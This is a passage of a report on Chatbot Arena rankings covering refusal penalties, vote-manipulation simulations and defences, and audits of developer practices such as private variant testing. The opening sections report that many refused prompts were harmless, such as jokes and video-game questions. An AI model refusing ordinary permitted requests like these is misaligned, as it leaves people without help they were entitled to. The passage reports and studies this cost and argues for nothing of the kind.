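Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles, and only 4% when the other model gave a normal answer. Voters were more forgiving when a model said it lacked the information or the ability. Among ethical refusals, one standard deviation of extra length added 9 percentage points to the win rate, so a refusal that gives a reason or offers an alternative seems to lose less often than a bare apology.

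Both models in a battle answer the same prompt, so an unpleasant or difficult request can't by itself explain why the refusing model lost. But models that refuse often may also be weaker in other ways. When Pasch adjusted for which two models were competing, the length of their answers and other factors, the penalty for an ethical refusal grew to 37.5 percentage points fewer wins and 32 points more losses.

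These figures allow a rough estimate of what refusals cost on the leaderboard. Count a tie as half a win. A normal answer then earns 0.36 + 0.31/2 = 0.515 of a win on average, and an ethical refusal earns 0.08 + 0.41/2 = 0.285, a difference of 0.23. A model that refuses 2% of prompts therefore loses

0.02 × 0.23 = 0.0046

or about half a percentage point of its overall win rate. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the cost is 3.2 points. Pasch's adjusted figures give a difference of about 0.35 per refusal and a cost of 4.8 points. Roughly 4 points is a fair summary of the two.

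The estimate assumes that the model would do as well on the refused prompts as on the rest if it answered them. It also assumes that users who get a refusal stay to vote, and that voters react to today's refusals as they did to refusals from models from 2024 or earlier. A refusal rate of 2% is realistic, given that ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data.

Four points is less than most models' margin of error, and nobody would notice it in a single week's ranking, but it is larger than the penalty for occasional dangerous answers. A model that gives a dangerous answer in one of every 500 battles loses about 0.7 points, even if voters always spot the danger. If a developer stopped its model from refusing anything, and one answer in 500 became dangerous as a result, the model would still gain about 3 points by these figures.

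### Some refusals deserve to lose

Refusals can have a low win rate even if the voting is sound. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks for subjects such as violence, hate and illegal activity, and it flagged only 30% of them. The other 70% included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A user who is refused help with a joke has good reason to prefer a model that helps.

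Voters chose refusals more often on flagged prompts (11% of battles) than on the rest (7%). On requests for help with illegal activity, refusals won 15% of battles, lost 34% and tied 51%. Excluding ties, refusals won 31% of battles on those requests, compared with 11% on unflagged prompts. The many ties may be cases where both models refused.

When ties count as half wins, refusals of unflagged prompts account for about 77% of what ethical refusals lost in Pasch's data. If all of those refusals were needless, most of the penalty is fair. A model that refused only the flagged requests would lose less than one point.

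That is probably too kind to the voters. The filter classifies a prompt by its text, so it can miss a harmless-looking question that is dangerous in context. Pasch also warns that the categories reflect one company's view of what is sensitive. Even on illegal requests, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won. Some of the winning answers may have found a safe way to help, and others may have given the user something they should not have had, but both count as wins.

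Refusals also affect which companies can compete. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena data to estimate a choice model, which infers from people's decisions how much they value each feature of a product. In their choice model, users decide whether to make a risky request and which language model to use, knowing that it may refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which left the risky requests to weaker open-source models. They conclude that if every model had to follow the same moderation rules, the market could become more concentrated among proprietary developers. This is a calculation about a hypothetical market, since Arena users don't choose the models in a battle.

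### Do refused users leave?

Votes come only from users who stay. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether a refusal makes people abandon the conversation, using logs of ordinary single-model chats. Some logs came from the early Arena site and its related demo, and the rest came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models.

Simply comparing refused users with the others would be misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the answer. Kireyev's solution relies on chatbots generating text partly at random, so that the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. In one case, two users gave the open model Vicuna-13B an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who carried on.

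Such close matches are scarce, so the main estimate uses all the conversations on risky subjects. From the content of each prompt, it predicts how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to send another message, and it uses both predictions to compare similar conversations. It aims at the quantity

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where Y(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, Y(0) is the same for an answer, and T = 1 limits the average to conversations in which the model did refuse.

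Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and data source, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. Adjusting for what users had asked made a big difference for some models. With the open model Koala-13B, users who were refused were 21 points less likely to continue before the adjustment and 3 points less likely after it.

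The method fails if an unmeasured factor, such as an attempt in the prompt to get around the model's rules, affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user stays. In six of the 13 cases, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result, so those estimates are fairly secure.

Users can also continue a conversation without being satisfied. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev found that 78% of their next messages that contained text repeated or escalated the refused request.

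An Arena battle is different, because when one model refuses, the user can usually still read the other's answer. But if even a few of these users close the page without voting, models that often refuse lose fewer battles than they otherwise would, and Pasch's figures understate how much users dislike being refused. Arena could check this by comparing the share of battles that end without a vote when one answer is a refusal with the share when neither is.

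## Simulations of vote manipulation and ranking stability

Researchers have also used Arena's records to test how the ranking would change if some of the votes were different. They delete, reverse or add votes in a stored set and repeat the Bradley-Terry calculation. Some want to know how firmly the votes support the published order, and others want to know how many false votes a cheat would need to change it. All of them worked on copies of the data, so the live ranking was not affected.

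### Two votes that decided first place

In an early Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first, just ahead of the older GPT-4-1106-preview. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that deleting two votes, about 0.003% of the total, put the older model first. In those two votes, the older model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

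Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, delete the votes that contribute most, and then recalculate the ranking exactly. They don't test every combination of votes because there are too many, with 1.65 billion ways to choose just two votes out of 57,477. The exact recalculation confirms every change they report, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would have had the same effect.

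Surprising results have the largest effect. It follows from the Bradley-Terry calculation that, for a model with n battles, mostly against close rivals, deleting one loss raises its score by roughly

695 × p / n

points, where p is the chance the scores gave it of winning that battle. If the model has fought 5,000 battles, deleting a loss to an equal opponent adds 0.07 points, and deleting a loss to an opponent it should beat 90% of the time adds 0.125. Two such upsets are worth a quarter of a point, while the model's margin of error is about 10 points either way. Two votes can therefore change the leader only when the top two models are practically tied, and a reader who already treats them as tied loses nothing when they swap places.

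Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other rankings.

| Data | Who or what decided the winner | Deletions that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Volunteers | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | The final score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, text | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena, questions about images | Volunteers | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
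| Arena, web development | Volunteers | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | Volunteers | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, had by far the most stable ranking. Huang and colleagues think its expert judges and carefully designed questions are likely reasons, and they suggest that Arena filter out uninformative prompts and ask voters how confident they are. But MT-bench compared only six models, so wider gaps between them may explain its stability just as well. The basketball result is also evidence against blaming the voters, because deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team even though the score of a game doesn't depend on anybody's taste.

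### Worst cases and random errors

Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied the same 57,477 votes and found that reversing three or deleting five changed which model ranked first. A reversal has a larger effect than a deletion because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. Huang and colleagues needed only two deletions. Both searches are approximate, so neither five nor two is certain to be the minimum.

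They also set a harder test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Across seven datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap. In the Arena data, reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, and reversing 12 separated their intervals.

Twelve reversed votes are surprisingly few to separate two models' intervals. The average model in these data had about 1,800 battles. By the rough formula above, 12 reversals would move two such models about 9 points relative to each other, but their 95% margins would add up to 32 points. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use a simplified formula for the intervals, so the result probably depends on models with very few battles or on narrower intervals than Arena publishes. For most models, separating the intervals should take many more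 votes.

In both studies, the researchers searched for the most damaging votes, whereas honest mistakes aren't chosen for their effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 well-chosen votes, about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order, but reversing 30 random votes hardly changed the ranking. Random errors matter only in much larger numbers. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and co-authors in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

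### Early estimates of vote rigging

Manipulated votes differ from random errors because a cheat can target the votes that affect the ranking. Arena hides the models' names partly to prevent this, but several studies show that a determined user can often work out which model wrote an answer. Most simulations of cheating assume that the cheat can identify the models.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack by adding false votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The attacker voted only when the favoured model seemed to be in the battle, and identified it correctly 95% of the time. It took 696 false votes to move the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Because the favoured model appeared in few battles, the attacker had to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast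 the 696 votes, and 206,000 to cast the 3,127.

A cheat who also votes in battles between other models wastes fewer prompts, because those votes affect the favoured model's position too. Min, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), using a similar set of 1.7 million votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 new battles to vote in, the cheat raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for a cheat who voted only in the favoured model's battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. However, the models typically started around 92nd place, and few readers would notice a rise to 82nd.

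### Votes, prompts and extra entries

Fleisig and colleagues simulated the widest range of tactics in a November 2026 paper. They used just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and let the simulated cheat add as many as 10,000 votes or prompts, or up to ten copies of an existing model.

| Tactic | Largest rise | How widely it worked |
|---|---|---|
| False votes, recalculating the ranking before each one | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 places |
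| False votes, following a simple rule | 15 places | 21 models rose more than 10 places |
| Honest votes on prompts in a favourable language | 15 places | Some models reached the top five |
| Adding copies of another model | 15 places | Most rises were between 1 and 7 places |
| Adding copies and choosing prompts | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

It often took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total, to raise a model two or three places. The 45-place rise is an extreme case, since 46 of the 55 models gained at most ten places from the same combination.

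The rises in the prompt simulations are probably too large. In one simulation, the model Reka Core climbed from 33rd place to 18th because its simulated supporters wrote in Hungarian. Fleisig and colleagues simulated these votes by copying existing Hungarian battles, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. If a model had done well in those 20 by luck, copying them thousands of times would preserve its inflated win rate, whereas new prompts would soon show its real strength. The researchers' regression supports this explanation, because models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because grouping prompts by broader traits, such as creativity or mathematics, still produced rises of up to 14 places.

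In the simulation, adding ten copies helped one model rise from 19th place to 4th. This assumes that each copy gets the same results as the original and that the leaderboard accepts ten nearly identical models. Ten copies are also a large addition to a list of 55 models, but a much smaller one to Arena's 427.

Changes to the list of models can have similar effects without any cheating. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the 57,477 votes, 28 others changed rank, one by 10 places. Doing so also removed 6.2% of the votes, so some of the movement may have come from having less data. Fleisig and colleagues found in their own dataset that including or excluding a family of models, such as all versions of Claude, could shift another model by up to four places. They compared this with deleting the same number of votes at random and found that the loss of votes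 explained only part of the movement.

Models rose in the ranking most easily when many rivals were less than 50 points above them. The top of Arena's text ranking was this close in November 2026, when the first ten places spanned 26 points.

### How many votes it would take now

Arena's text ranking now has over 9 million votes, about 90 times as many as Fleisig and colleagues used. When they cut their dataset to a quarter of its size or doubled it by resampling, a given rise in the ranking still took roughly the same percentage of votes. If that holds at Arena's present size, the 2% needed for a small rise comes to about 185,000 votes, and the 10% used for the largest rises to about 924,000. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the dataset sizes they tested. Arena's specialised rankings, some of which have closer to 100,000 votes, are easier to manipulate.

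New models are also easier targets, even in the large ranking, because a model's score depends mostly on its own battles. In late November 2026, the leader had 4,255 votes and the runner-up had 28,856. A hundred false wins against equally strong opponents would add about 8 points to a model with the leader's vote count, but only 1.2 points to one with the runner-up's. Fake reviews are likewise most effective for restaurants with few real reviews. If all 427 models were equally likely to be drawn, a manipulator would need about 21,000 battles to cast those hundred votes, though fewer in practice because many of the models are retired.

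### Making false votes harder

Without any defences, Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the cost of an attack at $440, almost all of it for the preparation needed to identify models. Arena has never been that exposed, since it already had bot detection and limits on how often people could vote. The total cost is

⌈N / m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of a prompt) + preparation

where N is the number of prompts a cheat needs and m is the number Arena allows per account. The brackets around N / m mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and lowering the limit m means that the cheat needs more accounts.

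Arena could also ignore prompts that someone has used before. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing a new prompt for each battle would cost $2.20 per prompt, so the 45,000 needed to move the second-placed model to first would cost $99,000. That estimate may be too high, because the attack Min and colleagues simulated still worked with prompts the cheat had not prepared for. Requiring logins also has a drawback, because honest voters may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous.

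A site can also look for users whose votes are unlike everyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a test that calculates how likely a user's votes would be if the user shared the crowd's preferences, then compares that likelihood with the same figure for simulated honest voters. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters look as unusual. The test caught cheats who voted at random in battles without the model they favoured, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Arena could catch this second group by publishing slightly altered scores, because their votes would follow the altered ranking, but honest readers would also see the wrong scores.

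The test can also flag up to one honest user in 100. Arena's 2024 release of 106,134 votes came from 49,382 people, so the test could have flagged nearly 500 honest voters. People with unusual tastes would be the most likely to lose their votes, which would make voters' tastes look more alike than they are.

Min and colleagues tried a filter that ignores who cast a vote and discards any vote that contradicts the existing scores too strongly. The strictest version discarded votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning, but cheating still gained 6 or 7 places, compared with about 10 without the filter. The filter also removes honest upsets. If one model should beat another 75% of the time, the filter discards the quarter of votes that go the other way, so the favourite wins every vote that remains.

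Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking for people whose votes always help the same model and preventing users from viewing many battles without voting. The second rule would affect many honest users, because most battles on Arena seem to end without a vote. Neither rule would easily catch a group that divided the battles among its members.

### Changing how the ranking counts votes

Login rules and filters don't stop people from shifting the ranking with honest votes on well-chosen prompts. To limit this, Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian prompts can't dominate the ranking. They also sketch a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each additional similar battle counts for less, but they didn't test either idea. Equal weights could make the ranking easier to manipulate if some groups are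 small. With 40 languages, each would account for 2.5% of the ranking, so a few dozen votes in a language that had only 100 would count for far more than they do now. A site would probably need a minimum size for each group.

They did test a defence against extra entries, called harmonic weighting. It counts wins by highly ranked models more than wins by low-ranked ones. A win by the model in place r has the weight

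(1 − β) + β / r

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. At β = 0 every win counts equally, as it does now. At β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts 0.325.

| β | Largest rise from extra entries | Average best rise per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places |

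Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which nearly halves the largest rise but doesn't lower the average. It also reverses the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models when nobody is cheating, and it favours models that are already ahead. If the first and tenth models split their battles against each other evenly, the first model's wins would count about three times as much as the tenth's, as if it had won 75% of the battles.

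The idea comes from elections. Kiribati has used the Borda count for some of its votes, and Nauru uses a harmonic version. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, tactical voting and fielding extra candidates worked in Kiribati but seem to have worked much less well in Nauru. This is encouraging, but voters in Nauru rank all the candidates, whereas an Arena vote compares only two models, so the elections can't show how well the method would work on Arena.

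### Who would gain from cheating

On Amazon, a seller who buys a fake review loses roughly the price of the product and gets a five-star rating on the right page. On Arena, most of a cheater's prompts don't lead to a useful vote. The reward can be larger, though, because a high rank brings publicity and may attract customers and investors. A large AI company that cheated would risk a scandal, as would a hotel chain, and chains seemed to fake fewer reviews than independent owners. The company can improve its chances of a high rank without false votes by testing several private variants and publishing the best one.

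Bettors have less reputation to lose. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, had a yes-or-no market on whether France's Mistral AI would have the highest Arena score at noon on 31 December 2025. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* records a trading volume of $447,000 from 531 traders. Similar bets continued in 2026, and the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) break ties by the alphabetical order of the models' names. A bettor only needs the ranking to be wrong when the bet closes, and can profit from a near-tie that a few votes might reverse. An attack at $99,000 would probably cost more than a bettor could win in a market of that size, but at $440 it would be tempting.

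None of these studies documents anyone buying votes on the live site. In a note in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' January 2025 paper, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have manipulated it with automated votes and made money betting on the result. Arena replied that its defences would stop such an attack, and the claim remains unconfirmed. The evidence for fake reviews is much stronger, because researchers watched Amazon sellers recruit reviewers on Facebook. Arena could look for cheating the way economists did with hotel reviews, by checking whether suspicious votes increase when someone stands to gain, such as in the days before a large bet closes.

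## Audits of developers and of the leaderboard operator

A developer can rise on Arena without false votes by testing private variants or by training a model on the prompts that Arena's users write. Arena can also affect the rankings, because it chooses how often each model appears in battles and when to retire it.

Most of the evidence on these practices comes from one audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this interest. They began the audit after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. Arena, which has its own interest in the matter, published a reply to the main claims.

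### Private variants

Arena leaves battles with unreleased models out of the data it publishes. To find these models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they credited it to that company.

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. Reka, a small startup, had one, and university labs had none. The quick changes at the top of the ranking also suggest heavy testing. In November 2024, Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that a company could hardly lead twice in a week with different models unless it had been testing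 several at once.

A model's output about who made it is imperfect evidence, because a model trained on another company's answers may give that company's name. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a big release, so Meta's lead over the other companies may not be typical.

Arena did not dispute the count for Meta. It denied that the testing was secret or reserved for favoured companies, and pointed out that it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants before a release. Developers who had read only the earlier rules might not have known they could do this.

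### The best of ten equal variants

Testing many variants raises the published score even if they are all equally good. Each variant's score is its true strength plus an error from the limited number of votes, and the variant with the highest score has probably had a lucky error. If a developer tests N equal variants and publishes the best score, that score is too high on average by

e_N × (standard error of one score)

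Here e_N is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws it is 1.54, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants should score about one and a half standard errors above its true level. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6.3 points.

| Equal variants tested | e_N | Expected overstatement with 3,000 votes each |
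|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 points |

Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The table gives a slightly higher figure because it ignores ties, which make results less variable. If three in ten battles end in a tie, the table's last figure falls to about 12, close to Arena's estimate.

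Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, though they give two different figures. Their summary of findings mentions about 100 points for ten variants, and their main text about 50 points for twenty. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ from one another, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. That is a fair criticism of the figures, but real variants do differ. If σ is the standard deviation of their true strengths, the expected gain from picking the best score becomes

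e_N × √(σ² + standard error²)

Suppose a developer tests ten variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The best score will be about 34 points above the variants' average. About 27 of those points reflect a real preference among Arena's voters for the chosen variant, and the other 7 are luck.

The effect of luck on a model's score shrinks as new votes come in. If the first 3,000 votes overstate the score by 11 points, the overstatement falls to about 1 point by 28,856 votes, the number the runner-up had in November 2026. The overstatement lasts longest for new models, which are also the ones in the news.

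The other 27 points remain, and much of the dispute is about whether they are a distortion. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the version people like best. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a competitor with better models but only one attempt can rank below a company with many attempts. Both are right. The selection doesn't mislead a reader who wants to know which published model Arena's voters prefer, but it may mislead one who takes the score as a sign of general quality, because the developer chose the variant for its appeal to those voters.

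In 2025, Arena announced a tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. It then planned to call the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Its current rules also mark such scores as preliminary. Waiting for new votes corrects for the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring of many variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and permanent publication of every variant's score, but Arena's plans included neither.

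Even without private testing, when every developer enters only one model, whoever leads a close ranking has probably had some luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks with fixed tasks by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the two joint leaders scored 79.2%, which was probably 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

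### Two copies on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without telling Arena that they were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models ranked between them.

Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two identical models should end up at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. The result therefore fits the Bradley-Terry calculation and doesn't reveal a fault in Arena's scoring. But a developer who could choose between the two scores would place four positions higher by publishing the better one.

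In a second test, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that wide in only about 3% of such pairs, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. The evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests, because the researchers describe the two scores as the highest and lowest they obtained.

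### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena's ranking differed from the one people could download. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which took second place. Developers found that the released version answered quite differently, and it came 32nd when Arena added it to the ranking.

The Decoder, a German news site about AI, reports that Meta acknowledged the experimental version only after users criticised it. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves, and said it would tighten its rules.

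The experimental version won because it answered differently, using the emojis and cheerful tone that Arena's voters tend to reward. Luck in picking the top variant can't account for a fall of 30 places, because the best of 27 equal variants, with 3,000 votes each, would gain only about 13 points from it.

In its reply to the audit a few weeks later, Arena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to accept, because the experimental Maverick was in the public ranking although Meta had not released it for download.

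### Unequal numbers of battles

A model that appears in more battles gets a more precise score, and its developer sees more prompts. Singh and colleagues measured how often each model appeared per day in the battles they had collected. The highest daily share reached by a single model was 34% for Google, 34% for OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

These figures exaggerate the usual difference because each describes a company's most exposed model on its busiest day. A company with many models on the site also has more chances to record an unusually high figure.

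The totals over the whole period are better evidence. Proprietary models, which their developers keep private, received 61.4% of the data. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. If the other 119 of the 243 models were proprietary, the average proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one.

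Arena disputed these totals because the researchers reported a share of only 8.8% of battles for open models, while its own statistics showed 40.9%. Most of this difference comes from definitions. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the audit's total to 38.6%.

Arena said that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give users a better experience, and that the biggest companies often had several of the best. This is a sensible way to run a free chatbot site, but it gives the companies that are already ahead more data to learn from. Arena's current rules give public models mostly equal chances of selection, which is closer to what the audit recommended.

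### Retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had effectively retired 205 of the 243 models by no longer showing them or showing them very rarely, although its code officially listed only 47 as retired. The figures come from the leaderboard's own records for March and April 2025. Arena had effectively retired 88% of open-weight and 89% of fully open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. It promised to mark retired models clearly and explain its rules better.

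Retiring a model can distort scores when the mix of prompts changes, because the model keeps its old results. In one of the researchers' simulations, model B beats model D in 90% of battles on one kind of task but only 20% on another. If both kinds are equally common and D stays in the ranking throughout, B wins 55% of their battles, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. If D retires while users are still asking only about the first kind, B's win rate against D stays at 90%, a lead of 382 points. With four models and 2,000 battles, retiring D halfway through changed the whole order, placing B and C too high and A and D too low.

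A second simulation tested the effect of missing links between models. If the models in a ranking split into two groups that never meet, no calculation can place one group relative to the other. The simulation ranked seven models in the wrong order when they had too few links and in the right order when they had plenty.

In both simulations, the researchers invented models designed to produce ranking errors. The simulations show that retiring models can put a ranking in the wrong order, but they don't measure how much retirement has affected Arena, where each model is usually compared with many others before it is retired.

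### Training on Arena's prompts

Developers who run their own models receive every prompt that Arena's users send to those models. When another company hosted a model, the developer could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Developers also collect more prompts when they add private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

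Old prompts are useful to developers because some of them recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere's models had received through Arena. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, and 9% were repeated exactly or almost exactly. Arena later limited votes for the most frequent prompts, which should make memorising them less useful.

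To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained a small Cohere model three times, using the same amount of training but drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between each version's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
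|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data improves results on Arena without making a model better in general.

Arena objected that no human had voted in this experiment. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from comparing models that differ in many ways. A model trained on Arena data might learn habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do, so the gain on the live site could be much smaller. The exam is also a narrow test of general quality because it measures knowledge, not how well a model helps someone write a letter. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but the size of the advantage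 among human voters remains unknown.

Arena considers such training acceptable. In a statement that The Decoder quotes, it said it is a good thing if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. Whether other users benefit depends on how closely their preferences match those people's, and the same problem arises with private variants.

### What a ranking rewards

Banning private tests wouldn't remove the advantage of making several attempts, because a developer could publish several near-copies openly. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, by Hays and colleagues, analyses this possibility. If ten developers each enter one model and all the models are equally good, each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

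Like any added model, a copy can also shift the other ranks, which may help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues proved that with enough models and votes, the benefit of the extra attempt outweighs any such harm for any model with a realistic but uncertain chance of winning. They also simulated votes using Arena's published scores from January 2026. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy, mostly where many models had similar scores. Copies helped more in specialised rankings such as coding, which have fewer votes per pair of models.

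Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. A model's score then can't exceed the score of any model that its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1510 and B scores 1525, B's score is lowered to 1510. If A scores 1525 and B scores 1510, both keep their scores. The developer's best score is A's in both cases, so entering B can't improve it.

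The rule also gives developers a reason to misreport. A company may have a strong paid model and an open one that could win among open models. If it truthfully ranks the paid model first, an unlucky score for that model would pull the open one down too. Private testing helps a developer find out which of its models is better, and Hays and colleagues consider it harmless as long as the votes from testing don't count toward the public score.

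Developers can also spend money on training for a particular test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study this as a game in which a higher rank brings a larger reward and extra training costs money. They prove that such games generally have no stable outcome, because whatever the developers choose, at least one would want to change its choice. For example, if two companies have nearly equal models, the one behind trains slightly more to overtake, and the other responds by doing the same, until the prize is no longer worth the cost. Then one gives up and the other cuts its spending, which makes overtaking cheap again.

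They propose that the organiser train every model on the same task before testing it, so that a developer's extra training makes little difference. In their case study, after the organiser's 3,000 training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the order of the models. This works when the test is fixed and the organiser can train the entries. Arena can't easily do the same with proprietary models or with prompts on every possible subject.

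Competition needn't make all models alike, however. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume that developers care about their win rate, which changes gradually, rather than their rank, which can jump after a tiny improvement. Under that assumption, competition can stabilize if the returns on extra investment diminish enough. In Arena's data, they found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their rivals, but kept their particular strengths. Some of the improvement in weak categories may be regression to the mean, since a score that is low by bad luck will usually be higher next time.

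### Arena's paying customers

Since September 2025, Arena has sold a service called AI Evaluations to businesses and to the companies it ranks. According to Constantin, customers receive detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. In *$100M in eight months* (2026), Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced annualised revenue of $100 million, which is a projection of current sales over a full year. Customers pay according to use, so the figure can fall as well as rise. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put $200 million into Arena in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

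The research firm Sacra says that Arena's income grows with the number of battles, votes and prompts that customers use. It infers from Arena's rapid growth that a few leading AI developers and large companies provided most of the early revenue. If private variants are part of what these customers pay for, a strict limit on variants would cost Arena money. Sacra estimates that Arena's smaller rival, Design Arena, also earns most of its revenue from contracts with leading AI developers, and that its annualised revenue reached $60 million in July 2026.

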